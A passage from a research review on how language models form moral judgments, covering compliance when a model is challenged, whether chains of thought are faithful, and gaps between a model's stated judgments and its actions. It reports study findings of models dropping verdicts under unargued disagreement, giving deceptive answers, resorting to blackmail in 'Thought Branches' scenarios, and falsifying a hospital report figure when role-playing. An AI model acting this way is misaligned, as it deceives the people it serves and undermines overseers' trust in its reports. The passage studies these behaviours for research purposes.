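A model may also have the opposite problem and drop its verdict just because someone disagrees. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models moral and factual questions with two possible answers. They then added a remark that experts or most people favoured one answer, without any supporting argument. When the remark contradicted a model's original answer to a moral question, the model switched about 37% of the time.

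Kim and Flanigan emphasise that the models switched towards the benchmark's answer about as often (36.8%) as away from it (37.1%), which they call direction-blind compliance. On factual questions, the models switched towards the benchmark's answer more often (40.2%) than away from it (31.8%). However, the models' original moral answers agreed with the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, about the rate that guessing would produce. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, a push towards either the "right" or the "wrong" answer is just a push towards the option the model didn't choose, so equal switching rates would follow automatically. Such low agreement, even from GPT-4o, may also mean that the question format was flawed.

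The rate of switching is more informative about dumbfounding than its direction, and it varied widely between models. GPT-4o abandoned 13–15% of its moral answers, and GPT-4o-mini abandoned 62–68%. Even when models had put more than 90% of their probability on a moral answer that matched the benchmark, they abandoned it 41% of the time.

If a model faced three challenges in an interview and had a 14% chance of giving in each time, a typical rate for GPT-4o in these data, 64% of its verdicts would survive all three. At 37%, only a quarter would survive, and at 65%, about 4%. An experimenter could easily mistake these losses for the effect of good counter-arguments, even though none of the challenges contained an argument.

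Asking for reasoning first doesn't solve the problem. In Kim and Flanigan's experiment, a chain of thought made the models more likely to follow the added remark, and an instruction to judge independently of what others think made them less likely to follow it, in both directions in each case. That instruction might keep a model from giving in too easily, but it could also make the model ignore a good argument, which would look like the stubbornness the experiment is meant to detect.

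A better design would compare the effects of different objections. One group of conversations would include the real counter-argument, another would include an equally firm "I disagree" with no reason, and a third would push the model to condemn the act more strongly. Condemnation would have to fall more after the counter-argument than after the unexplained disagreement to show that losing the reason mattered.

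Compliance could also produce a false case of dumbfounding. A model that is told repeatedly that no reason is left may agree that it has none, as Royzman's students did, while still treating the act as harmful. The experimenter can check for this by asking in a new conversation, without the earlier argument, whether the siblings' relationship would suffer. The same check is less reliable with people, because they remember the interview and may want to look consistent.

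### Could training produce the same pattern?

When developers train a chat model on ratings of its replies, a reply that approves of incest or cannibalism is likely to score badly. Over many examples, the model could learn to condemn whatever resembles these topics. It would then reach a firm verdict without any argument and give reasons only when asked, which would look much like intuition from the outside.

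Something similar may happen to people. In *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, McHugh and colleagues propose the theory that people learn to put acts into categories such as "wrong" through repetition. Most people meet a taboo like incest only when someone calls it wrong, perhaps with an expression of disgust, and changes the subject. The category becomes very stable, but people get little practice explaining it. McHugh and colleagues give the example of a Scottish parliamentary committee that took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, without debating it.

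If that is how human dumbfounding arises, a model trained to avoid offensive replies would be a fairly close parallel, since it too would have been trained more on giving the verdict than on giving reasons. If Haidt is right that a flash of revulsion causes it, the parallel is much looser, because the same behaviour would have a different cause in the model. So evidence that training produced a model's condemnation would not settle whether the condemnation resembles an intuition, since that depends partly on which theory of human intuition is correct.

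The training explanation can be tested, for example by comparing a model before and after its developer turned it into a chat assistant. The research in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* includes such a comparison for other moral biases in Llama 3.1. If the version trained only to predict text already condemns Julie and Mark, the condemnation comes at least partly from what people have written. That text includes two decades of discussion of this story, so the experimenter would also need to test new taboos.

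Varying how offensive the stories are can also help show whether a model's verdicts come from training against offensive material. Breaking a promise to a dying mother harms nobody, but the story contains nothing that a content filter would flag. Such training should therefore affect verdicts on incest and cannibalism much more than verdicts on the promise. The model's verdicts have to be compared with human ones, because people also judge the stories differently. In the mostly Middle Eastern and North African sample, 64% initially called eating the dog wrong, but only 30% said the same of breaking the promise. Refusals to discuss the more explicit stories need to be recorded separately.

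GPT-5 condemned the acts but often helped anyway, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that training gave it a general aversion to taboo subjects. Such an aversion should have made it refuse to help as well. Training therefore did not affect its behaviour in the same way as its verdicts.

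## Does written moral reasoning produce the verdict or justify it afterwards?

A chain of thought can change a model's moral verdict, but its arguments are often a poor guide to why the model reached that verdict. If the chain only justified a verdict that was already fixed, it would be like the lawyer in Haidt's account of moral reasoning and would not count as reflection. Researchers test for this by interfering with the reasoning or by predicting the answer before the reasoning starts. Most of these experiments use maths, games or software tasks, and only a few use moral questions.

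*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls reasoning post hoc when the answer is determined before the chain of thought begins. Such reasoning can still accurately describe how the model reached its answer. For example, a model may reach a verdict by comparing five lives with one in a single forward pass, and then write that five is more than one. Writing this didn't affect the verdict, but it correctly describes the comparison that produced it.

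### Four ways to test a chain

Suppose a model reasons about the footbridge case and then endorses the push. An experimenter can do four things:

- Cut the reasoning short after each sentence and demand a verdict. If the answer is "push" from the first sentence onwards, the later sentences didn't change it.
- Replace the chain with one that argues against pushing, taken from another run. If the model still says "push", its verdict doesn't depend on the argument in front of it.
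- Insert an error, such as a statement that the stranger's body would not stop the trolley. A model that relies on its reasoning should now reject the push.
- Train a probe to predict the verdict from the model's activations at the end of the question, before it has written anything.

*Lie to Me* (2026) traces the cutting and error tests to earlier work on Claude models, and describes faithfulness as varying with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning chain. Results from arithmetic tasks are therefore weak evidence about how faithful a model's reasoning is on moral dilemmas.

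A verdict that doesn't change under these tests may have been easy to reach. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that, on non-moral questions, models with a strong initial belief mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when the initial belief was weak. So when thinking mode changed a model's rationale label but not its verdict, as often happened in Madur's experiment, the reasoning wasn't necessarily unfaithful.

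### Cutting moral reasoning short

The best evidence from moral judgments concerns honesty. *Think Before You Lie* found that models recommended the honest option more often after reasoning than when they had to answer immediately, and that longer reasoning generally strengthened the effect. When the researchers forced an answer after each sentence of reasoning, the model's choice sometimes switched back and forth before settling, so in these runs at least, the verdict was not fixed at the start. But part of the shift toward honesty came from the request to reason, which could make a model's forced answer honest before it had written anything.

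The researchers then cut off reasoning chains by Gemma 3 27B just before the decision appeared and had Gemini 3 Flash predict how each would end. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the chains that ended in honesty but only about 53% of those that ended in deception. The researchers describe the second figure as no better than chance and conclude that something outside the written reasoning drives the decision to deceive.

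Even after they were cut, the reasoning chains contained evidence of whether they would end in deception. Out of 100 deceptive and 100 honest chains, Gemini would have predicted deception 56 times and been right 53 times. Half of the sample ended in deception, so guesses of deception would have been right only about half the time. Gemini identified about half of the deceptive chains, and the rest looked like chains that would end in honesty. The cut removed about 240 words on average, which may have included the consideration that decided the outcome.

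The paper's explanation is that honest answers are more stable than deceptive ones. Rewording the question, sampling a new chain of reasoning or adding random noise to the activations all reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. Writing a chain of reasoning might therefore change a verdict partly by disturbing an unstable answer, regardless of the chain's content. The reasoning would then affect the verdict without giving the model a reason for it. Researchers need to rule out this effect before attributing a changed verdict to reflection.

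A game without moral content shows in more detail when a choice forms. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They repeatedly interrupted its reasoning and made it choose one of four directions. Over the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave an average probability of 0.35 to the move it eventually made, compared with 0.25 for guessing. It changed its preferred move six times on average before settling about halfway through. When the written reasoning also included a decision, that statement typically appeared 523 tokens after the model had settled.

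The model therefore seems to have used the first half of a typical chain to choose a move, and the second half did not change that choice. If moral chains work the same way, one chain can contain both reflection and justification, so it is a mistake to classify the whole chain as one or the other.

### Changing what the chain contains

The effect of altering a chain of thought depends heavily on how the experimenter alters it. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses scenarios in which a model can resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing. Inserting sentences that the researchers wrote or took from another model had almost no effect on what the model did. Resampling the model's own reasoning had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence the blackmail or whistleblowing stopped completely.

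A model may notice that an inserted sentence doesn't fit and correct for it, so the error test can understate how much the reasoning affects the verdict. Resampling can overstate a sentence's effect, since changing one sentence lets everything after it change too. Even under resampling, sentences about self-preservation had little effect in the blackmail chains, although a reader might have taken self-preservation for the motive.

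Removing single steps to test whether the answer depends on them can also mislead. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks such as classifying the tone of film reviews and solving maths problems. It reports that fewer than 18% of steps were necessary to the answer in general-purpose models, while models trained to reason by reinforcement learning relied on their steps more. But when a chain makes the same point three times, removing any one of the three sentences can leave the answer unchanged, even though the answer may depend on that point. Moral reasoning often repeats points this way.

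Okcu and colleagues also transplanted reasoning from one decision in the grid to another, and the model's forced choice tended to match the transplanted reasoning. The equivalent moral experiment would take a model that is about to reject the push and give it the first half of one of its own reasoning chains in favour of pushing.

Researchers can also test this less directly by adding a cue to the question and checking whether the reasoning explains the cue's effect. In experiments by Blandfort and colleagues, some attempts to push a model towards one group moved it in the opposite direction. The written reasoning in those cases typically contained discussion of fairness or discrimination, which plausibly explains the reversal.

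### Predicting the verdict before any reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models' decisions to call a software tool or reply without one. A simple probe predicted the decision before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. The probe scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers then added a direction to the model's activations that pushed it towards or away from using a tool. This reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, and the chain of thought often argued for the new decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it couldn't play music. With the direction added, the model argued for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

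This is a striking case of rationalisation, but it doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect on the decision. The researchers kept pushing the model towards a decision while it wrote its chain of thought, and at the strongest setting Qwen3-4B changed its decision more often with thinking on than off. On one benchmark, pushing towards tool use changed 62% of decisions with thinking and 29% without. If the reasoning had only justified a decision already made, turning it on should have made no difference, so it seems to have amplified the push.

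Other tasks give different results, so whether a model decides early evidently depends on the task. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes at four points in a model's reasoning, from a quarter of the way through to the end, showed the decision forming late instead of gradually. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe found no sign of the final answer to artificial logic puzzles before the reasoning began.

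A probe of moral verdicts could also predict nearly every verdict without detecting a decision. Most models accept the switch and reject the push, so the probe would only need to identify which dilemma the model was given.

Repeating one dilemma avoids this problem. The same prompt produces the same activations each time, apart from tiny numerical differences, so they can't predict which runs will end in "push". Any variation in the verdicts must arise later, either in the chain or in the random choice of the final answer. In *Think Before You Lie*, Gemma was over 90% confident of its answer once it had finished reasoning, yet new chains often reversed its deceptive answers. Most of the variation in those dilemmas must therefore have arisen in the chain, though not necessarily from its arguments.

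### Explaining first in everyday conflicts

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 100 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. The models could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither. Having the models explain before giving a verdict, instead of after, changed 22.8% of their verdicts.

Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts, although it added no reasoning. In GPT-4.1, moving the instructions changed 39% of verdicts, while explaining before giving a verdict changed 21%. The models also contradicted themselves on about 8% of posts when nothing changed. The noise here was probably higher, because the 100 posts included an unusually large share where the blame was unclear. The number of changed verdicts therefore doesn't measure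 how much the reasoning contributed. Explaining first did make the models slightly less likely to blame one side alone (67.2% of verdicts instead of 71.0%).

Reasoning that looked like careful reconsideration did not make verdicts more consistent. Three reasoning-trained models re-checked their conclusions in 45.8% of their chains. On posts where they re-checked under all three versions of the prompt, the verdicts agreed across versions 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% on posts where they never re-checked. Re-checking may not be the cause, since the models tended to re-check on the same posts, presumably the most ambiguous ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the reasoning of one model, QwQ, as performative because it kept writing "but wait" without becoming more consistent.

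### The same lofty style for every dilemma

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* questions language models' moral reasoning because of its style. Thirteen models responded to six dilemmas under three kinds of prompt, and other language models placed the more than 600 replies on Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral reasoning. The scale has six stages, from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules, to universal principles. About half of adults reason mainly at stage 4, but 86% of the replies were at stages 5 and 6.

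The average stage barely changed between dilemmas, and the paper reports consistency above 0.90 for every model. It calls this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models the language of mature moral thought without the reasoning behind it. Some models' justifications also didn't match their choices, most clearly those of GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B.

The alternative is that the scale is too coarse to register how the replies differed. Kohlberg meant his stages to describe the form of an argument, not its conclusion, and the models' conclusions varied a great deal:

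| Dilemma | Average stage | Choice across models |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 5.61 | Nearly always breaks the rule |
| Stealing a drug for a dying wife | 5.54 | Mixed |
| Overloaded lifeboat | 5.47 | Mixed |
| Broken promise | 5.40 | Nearly always breaks the rule |
| Doctor telling the truth | 5.32 | Nearly always follows the rule |
| Stolen food | 5.28 | Nearly always breaks the rule |

The small differences in average stage may matter more than they appear to. If every reply were at stage 5 or 6, an average of 5.28 would mean that 28% of replies were at stage 6, and an average of 5.61 would mean 61%. The reported consistency also doesn't show that a model gives indistinguishable replies to different dilemmas. The paper computes an intraclass correlation with models as the subjects, which is high when some models reliably score above others.

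The paper's figures also have problems. The published distribution of stages implies an overall average of about 5.12, lower than the average for any of the six dilemmas. The paper argues that a model trained mainly for coding, with less moral training, scored lower, but Qwen3-30B Coder averaged 5.33, higher than the similarly sized Qwen3-32B at 5.00. The paper acknowledges that people still need to check the automated scores and that Kohlberg's top stages resemble what developers reward, which makes the argument partly circular.

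The mismatch between reasons and choices would be stronger evidence, but it depends on what counts as a match. The paper treats breaking a rule as the "principled" choice. If a model refuses to throw someone out of the lifeboat because nobody may be used as a means, it would therefore be scored as having a high-stage reason and a low-stage action, even though the reason supports the action. Across all the models, reasons and choices were strongly associated (0.61, where 1 is a perfect association).

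The coarse scale probably explains the uniformity better. The ventriloquism hypothesis could still be true, since models clearly tend to use lofty language. But the study never altered a chain of reasoning to see whether the verdict changed, and a stock phrase can influence a verdict just as an original one can.

### Grading the steps

Finer methods do find variation within a chain of reasoning. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason in four steps and had another model score each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories. The top-scoring theory changed from one step to the next in 55% to 58% of cases, and only 16% to 18% of chains kept the same one throughout.

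Even a change of a few points could produce one of these switches, because the leading theory averaged only 24 to 29 points, when an even split would give 20. All three models leaned towards utilitarianism at the third step, when prompted to consider several perspectives. Still, a single Kohlberg stage would not show these shifts within a chain.

In a related experiment, Huang and colleagues found that six OpenAI models using structured reasoning matched the benchmarks' moral answers 60.8% of the time when they could draw on any theory, and 53.4% when they had to keep to one. Restricting the models' reasoning seems to have affected their verdicts, although the instruction to use one theory could also have affected the verdicts without changing the reasoning first.

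Few researchers grade moral reasoning. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. All but one assessed verdicts, and 48% asked for justifications.

MoReBench (2025) grades the reasoning itself on 1,000 dilemmas. Its 23,018 criteria, written by 53 experts in moral philosophy, specify what good reasoning about each case should contain, so two models that reach the same verdict can get very different scores. In Huang and colleagues' summary of the results, the usual scaling laws, under which larger models do better, failed to predict moral reasoning ability, and models favoured particular ethical theories. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, however, larger models tended to get higher Kohlberg scores, which may mean that they sound more principled without covering the relevant considerations any better.

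A high score on MoReBench doesn't show that the reasoning produced the verdict. A good lawyer could meet every criterion while defending a conclusion chosen beforehand. Samway and colleagues found that reasons correspond more closely to choices when the reasons come first. This is a little more relevant, but it is a correlation across models.

### What would distinguish reflection

Variation between runs offers a way to measure how much the chain contributes. Let *r* be the probability of "push" after a particular chain, and *p* the average of *r* over all the chains the model might write. The share of the variation in verdicts that arises in the chain is

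*S* = Var(*r*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose *p* is 0.4. If every chain leaves the probability at 0.4, *S* is 0 and the reasoning doesn't affect the verdict. If half the chains raise it to 0.7 and half lower it to 0.1, *S* is 0.09/0.24, or about 38%. If every chain moves it to 0 or 1, *S* is 100%.

A high *S* is necessary for reflection here but not sufficient, because a model might happen to open with "I would push him" and spend the next page defending that sentence. The experimenter should calculate *S* after each sentence. If *S* jumps to its final value at the opening sentence, the rest is justification after the fact. If *S* rises as the model brings in the five lives or the use of the stranger's body, those considerations may be producing the verdict.

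To confirm this, the experimenter could resample the chain from the point where one of these considerations appears. If the model is reflecting, chains that raise the stranger's death should move the verdict against pushing, and chains that raise the five lives should move it toward pushing. If any new text of the same length has the same effect, the text is only disturbing the model, as *Think Before You Lie* suggests for deceptive answers.

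None of this works for a model that gives the same verdict every time, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then zero. GPT-4o almost always rejects the push. For such a model, the experimenter has to change the facts partway through the reasoning, for example by revealing that the "stranger" is a mannequin, and check whether the verdict changes along with the argument.

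## Does deliberation bring a model's actions into line with its own moral judgment?

Reasoning about what is at stake makes some language models less likely to do what they have judged to be wrong. Reblitz-Richardson found this in both of the small models that acted against their own judgment measurably more often under pressure. The same reasoning also made models less willing to break a rule when breaking it was the only way to protect someone.

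A model may not act in line with its own verdict on a dilemma. GPT-5, for instance, often helped with harmless taboo acts that it condemned. To find out whether deliberation brings actions into line with judgments, an experimenter has to ask the same model for both in the same case.

### A false figure in a hospital report

In one of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, Dana works in a hospital office and must report the average wait in the emergency room. The true figure is 38 minutes. The state health board pays a bonus for an average under 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. Dana can enter 38 minutes with a note that staff filled in some hours by hand, enter 29 minutes after adjusting those hours, or ask for more time.

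The model gets this story in two separate conversations. In one, it reads about Dana in the third person, reasons in writing and says which option Dana should choose. In the other, the prompt begins "You are Dana" and the model must reply with a single letter. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when answering as Dana it chose to enter 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

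Each scenario has a twin without the pressure. The twin of Dana's scenario keeps the three options but replaces the bonus and the jobs with mundane details, such as a new tracking system due in the spring. OLMo-3 no longer entered the false figure in most runs. The twins are necessary because a model's answers can also differ between the two conversations by chance, or because "you" has replaced "Dana". Reblitz-Richardson cites an earlier test without twins in which nine models reversed 47.6% of their choices between judging and acting. That test sampled each choice only once, so random variation could account for many of the reversals.

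### How often the models contradicted themselves

The main set had 248 scenarios with five kinds of pressure, including loyalty to a group and the temptation to take a forbidden shortcut. Reblitz-Richardson selected 136 in which OLMo-3 gave a stable judgment and took the wrong option in at least some runs. In 19% of these scenarios, the model acted against its own judgment in most of its 32 runs. The rate was 10% in the twins and 58% under a standing instruction to do wrong.

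The 19% doesn't estimate how often OLMo-3 acts against its judgment in general, because the selection of scenarios depended on its actions. The difference from the twins is also borderline, with a 95% interval from 0 to 19 points. Comparing the model's probabilities is more precise, because a 51% probability of choosing the wrong option isn't counted as a full violation. The table gives the average probability of the wrong option in the selected scenarios.

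| | Acting | Judging | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pressure | 44% | 26% | 18 points |
| Pressure removed | 28% | 16% | 12 points |

By this measure, pressure added 5.4 points to the difference between judgment and action (interval 2.1 to 8.6). Most of the difference was there without pressure, probably because the model had reasoned before judging but not before acting. When OLMo-3 also gave its judgment as a single letter, the difference shrank to 8.4 points with pressure and 5.5 without. Much of what looks like acting against a judgment may therefore be a difference between direct and reasoned answers.

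Inconsistent judgments could also produce a false gap, and OLMo-3 chose a different option in 30% of scenarios when Reblitz-Richardson reworded them. If inconsistency explained the result, the effect of pressure should have been smaller in scenarios where the model gave the same judgment under all four wordings, but it was larger, at 7.9 points.

Reblitz-Richardson then tested five models on a larger set of 586 scenarios. This time, none of the scenarios was chosen based on the models' actions, and the models gave every answer as a single letter.

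| | Points added by pressure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.1 | −0.7 to 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.8 | −2.3 to 0.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without reasoning | −0.1 | −1.1 to 0.8 |

Ordering the models to do wrong shifted each one's results by 50 points or more, so the test could have detected a large effect in any of them. Averaged over all scenarios, the effects in OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 are small. Qwen2.5 may also have a gap in the scenarios that tempt it, but there were too few of these to tell.

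Meta's Llama-3.1 Instruct and Ai2's Tulu 3 share the same pretrained weights, so the difference between them must come from later training, but the two developers' methods differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Tulu 3 already showed no gap after the first stage of Ai2's training, in which a model learns from example replies. The developer doesn't predict the result either, since Ai2 also made OLMo-3, whose result differed from Tulu 3's.

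OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 gave in to pressure in mostly different scenarios. Reblitz-Richardson's selection procedure picked 110 of the 586 scenarios for OLMo-3 and 118 for Llama-3.1. Only 23 scenarios were picked for both, about as many as two random selections would share, so the two models seem to give in for largely unrelated reasons.

### Reasoning about the stakes before acting

For the deliberation test, Reblitz-Richardson gave OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 the scenarios that had tempted each of them and asked them to think about what was at stake before acting, with a limit of 512 tokens. In the control condition, the models had the same limit but restated the situation in detail without evaluating anything. Reblitz-Richardson then forced an answer and measured the probability of the wrong option. Negative figures in the table mean that reasoning made the wrong option less likely.

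| | OLMo-3 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 130 | 114 |
| Runs that finished reasoning within the limit | 8% | 90% |
| Reasoning compared with restatement | −7.7 points | −35.0 points |
| Reasoning compared with a restatement cut short | −11.2 points | −32.0 points |
| 64 tokens of reasoning compared with restatement | +2.4 points | −20.5 points |
| Reasoning compared with restatement, pressure removed | −5.2 points | −20.8 points |

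All these differences are statistically significant except OLMo-3's +2.4. Extra length can't explain the improvement, because the restatements had the same token limit. Interruption can't explain OLMo-3's result either, because cutting its restatements short made the wrong option slightly more likely.

The models faced different scenarios, and OLMo-3 nearly always had to answer in the middle of its reasoning, so the two columns don't show that reasoning works better in Llama-3.1. When Reblitz-Richardson let OLMo-3 continue to 2,048 tokens in 16 scenarios, its choice stayed the same in 12 and changed in the other four, though not always in the same direction.

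Part of the effect may come from a reminder that a moral norm applies. In a further condition, OLMo-3 did no reasoning, but its restatement began with a sentence naming the norm at stake. That sentence lowered the probability of the wrong option by 2.5 points, about a third of the effect of reasoning (32%, interval 18% to 64%). Nobody ran this condition on Llama-3.1.

Reasoning lowered the probability of the wrong option by more points under pressure than without it, which might suggest that it helps a model resist temptation. The arithmetic allows a simpler explanation. Let *p* be the probability of the wrong option after a restatement, and suppose that reasoning leaves a fraction *k* of it. The drop is then

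(1 − *k*) × *p*,

which is larger whenever *p* is larger, even if *k* never changes. In Llama-3.1, *k* was 0.30 with pressure and 0.32 without, so the published drops imply falls from about 50% to 15% and from about 31% to 10%. In OLMo-3, *k* was 0.72 and 0.73. Reasoning seems to have discouraged the wrong option in general, by much the same proportion whether or not the model had anything to gain. The data could still hide an extra effect on temptation of up to about a third of the total in OLMo-3 and two fifths in Llama-3.1.

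*Think Before You Lie* also found that deliberation favored honesty in the models it tested, including OLMo-3 7B, but it measured which option a model recommended, not what it did in a role. The paper contrasts this result with experiments in which people lied less under time pressure. If those experiments are right, reflection has opposite effects on honesty in people and in these models.

Reasoning can also make a model's actions more consistent with its own information when no moral question is involved. In the grid game that Okcu and colleagues studied, gpt-oss-20b sometimes walked into a wall even though it correctly said the way was blocked when asked separately. The researchers used the model's activations to estimate where it believed it was, and its past moves to estimate which squares it preferred. They calculated how much worse its move was than the best available move, according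 to those estimates. This shortfall fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the model's position became harder to read from its activations. The preference estimates were rough, predicting only 45% of new moves after reasoning.

### When keeping the rule lets someone come to harm

In the main scenarios, the option that followed the norm was nearly always also the less harmful one, so a model that moved towards it could have been respecting a rule or protecting people. Reblitz-Richardson therefore built 264 more scenarios in which a written rule requires approval before anyone acts, but waiting for approval causes an absent person a loss. The model can follow the rule, openly break it to prevent the loss, or choose a middle course, typically logging the request and contacting the approver, which obeys the rule but comes too late to prevent the loss. The model's character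 gains nothing personally from breaking the rule.

The table shows how reasoning changed the choices, in percentage points.

| | OLMo-3 | Llama-3.1 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rule and prevent the loss | −7.6 | −5.0 | −29 |
| Follow the rule | +12.3 | −2.2 | +22 |
| Middle course | −4.7 | +7.1 | +7 |

For OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1, these are changes in probability compared with the restatement. For gpt-oss-20b, they are changes in the number of scenarios in which it chose each option, compared with direct answers. The gpt-oss-20b figures therefore lack a control for length and include changes due to chance. But chance would not favour one direction so strongly. Of the model's 44 direct switches between breaking the rule and following it, 42 were towards following it.

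The forced answers also may not accurately represent how gpt-oss-20b answers without reasoning. They matched its freely sampled direct answers in 69% of one set of test cases and 77% of another, below the 80% that Reblitz-Richardson had required in advance. Even a perfect measure would probably have fallen short of 80%, because the sampled answers vary.

Llama-3.1 behaved differently from the other two models. After a restatement, it gave breaking the rule a probability of 85%. Reasoning lowered this probability, but the drop was only a seventh as large as the drop for the wrong option in the main scenarios. The model also shifted towards contacting the approver rather than silently letting the loss happen. Perhaps its reasoning gave some weight to the person at risk, but other differences between the two sets of scenarios could explain the smaller effect.

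These results count against the general claim that reflection favours outcomes over rules, since in OLMo-3 and gpt-oss-20b it favoured a rule over preventing harm. They are weaker evidence against Greene's theory, because breaking an approval rule to protect someone has no victim, so there may be no aversion for reflection to override. The results fit more easily with Kahane's doubt that slow thinking belongs to one type of verdict. They also fit more easily with the finding that people give a rule's text more weight when they have time to think, though Claude Sonnet 5 gave it slightly less weight with more reasoning effort.

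A consequentialist could also justify following the rule. Someone who thinks carefully about approval procedures may conclude that they prevent more harm than they cause, and that people who bypass them in an apparent emergency are often mistaken. Developers also have reasons to train models to stay within their permissions, and a chain of thought may lead a model to apply that training. A model's choices alone don't show whether it treats the rule as binding or expects obedience to work out better in the long run.

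These results also do not show that reasoning led the models away from their own judgment. Reblitz-Richardson asked gpt-oss-20b for a separate, reasoned judgment in scenarios where reasoning had changed its action. The judgment clearly supported one of the two actions in 31 scenarios. In 25 of them, it supported the action the model chose after reasoning, even though that action left the person at risk worse off.

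All the scenarios in this set follow one pattern, and language models wrote them, as they did the main set. Claude and GPT each wrote half, so the dilemmas reflect what those models treat as temptation. In the main set, OLMo-3 acted against its judgment in 23% of the selected GPT-written scenarios and 15% of the Claude-written ones, a difference that may be due to chance. The human comparison was minimal. Reblitz-Richardson reviewed ten of the approval scenarios and chose to break the rule in nine. The largest of the five models has 21 billion parameters, so the experiments provide little evidence about the much larger commercial systems.

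### Advice that departs from stated values

Other researchers compare a model's behaviour with its general values rather than with its judgment of the same case. The match is usually poor. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.3 between the values models claim and those they act on, and only 0.4 among 55 people.

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested whether reasoning brings a model's advice closer to its stated values. They extended a measure from *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) and collected 4,941 requests for advice on personal and social questions. For each request, a model first stated whether advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral towards each of ten values, such as security, tradition and achievement. It then wrote a fast reply without reasoning and a slow one after four steps of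 reasoning. Other language models identified the values in each reply. The table gives the agreement between stated values and replies on 500 requests, where 1 is perfect and random labels score about 0.30.

| | Fast | Slow | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | −0.038 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | +0.021 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 0.477 | 0.432 | −0.045 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | −0.043 |

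Reasoning lowered agreement in three of the four models. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", meaning reasoning that looks principled but doesn't make behaviour match the principles. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, reasoning moved the choices of one of these models, Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 35 points *towards* its own judgment, so the opposite results must come from the tests, not the model.

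The scoring probably explains some of the contrast, because Rakshit and colleagues count a reply as neutral on any value it doesn't mention. If a model answers that advice should encourage security, kindness and achievement, and then writes a reply about security alone, its agreement score falls even though it hasn't contradicted itself. GPT-4o's reasoning often mentioned values such as achievement and power that its reply left out, which may just mean that the reply was more focused.

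The effect is also small. Moving from "encourage" to "neutral" on one value counts as one step. On the full set of requests, GPT-4o's fast replies averaged 3.4 steps from its stated positions across all ten values, and its slow replies averaged 3.6. No control condition had the model write something else of the same length before replying, so the change may not come from the content of the reasoning.

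Correcting GPT-4o's final replies brought them more into line with its stated values than correcting its reasoning did. When other models checked its fast replies against those values and rewrote them, agreement rose from 0.451 to as much as 0.577. Revising the reasoning left agreement between 0.431 and 0.444, about the same as for uncorrected slow replies. The rewriting used the same scoring method as the final test, which favours the rewritten replies, but human raters who expressed a preference also chose them about two thirds of the time.

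A model can give two answers that seem not to match and still be acting on its own moral judgment. In Hosseini and colleagues' kidney cases, thinking made most models blame a patient more but did not make them more willing to act on that blame. The models rated the unfairness of deciding by the patient's behaviour at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while people rated it at 3.9. In most of the relevant chains of thought, the models acknowledged the patient's responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness. They were therefore acting on their stated judgment that blame should not decide who gets a kidney.
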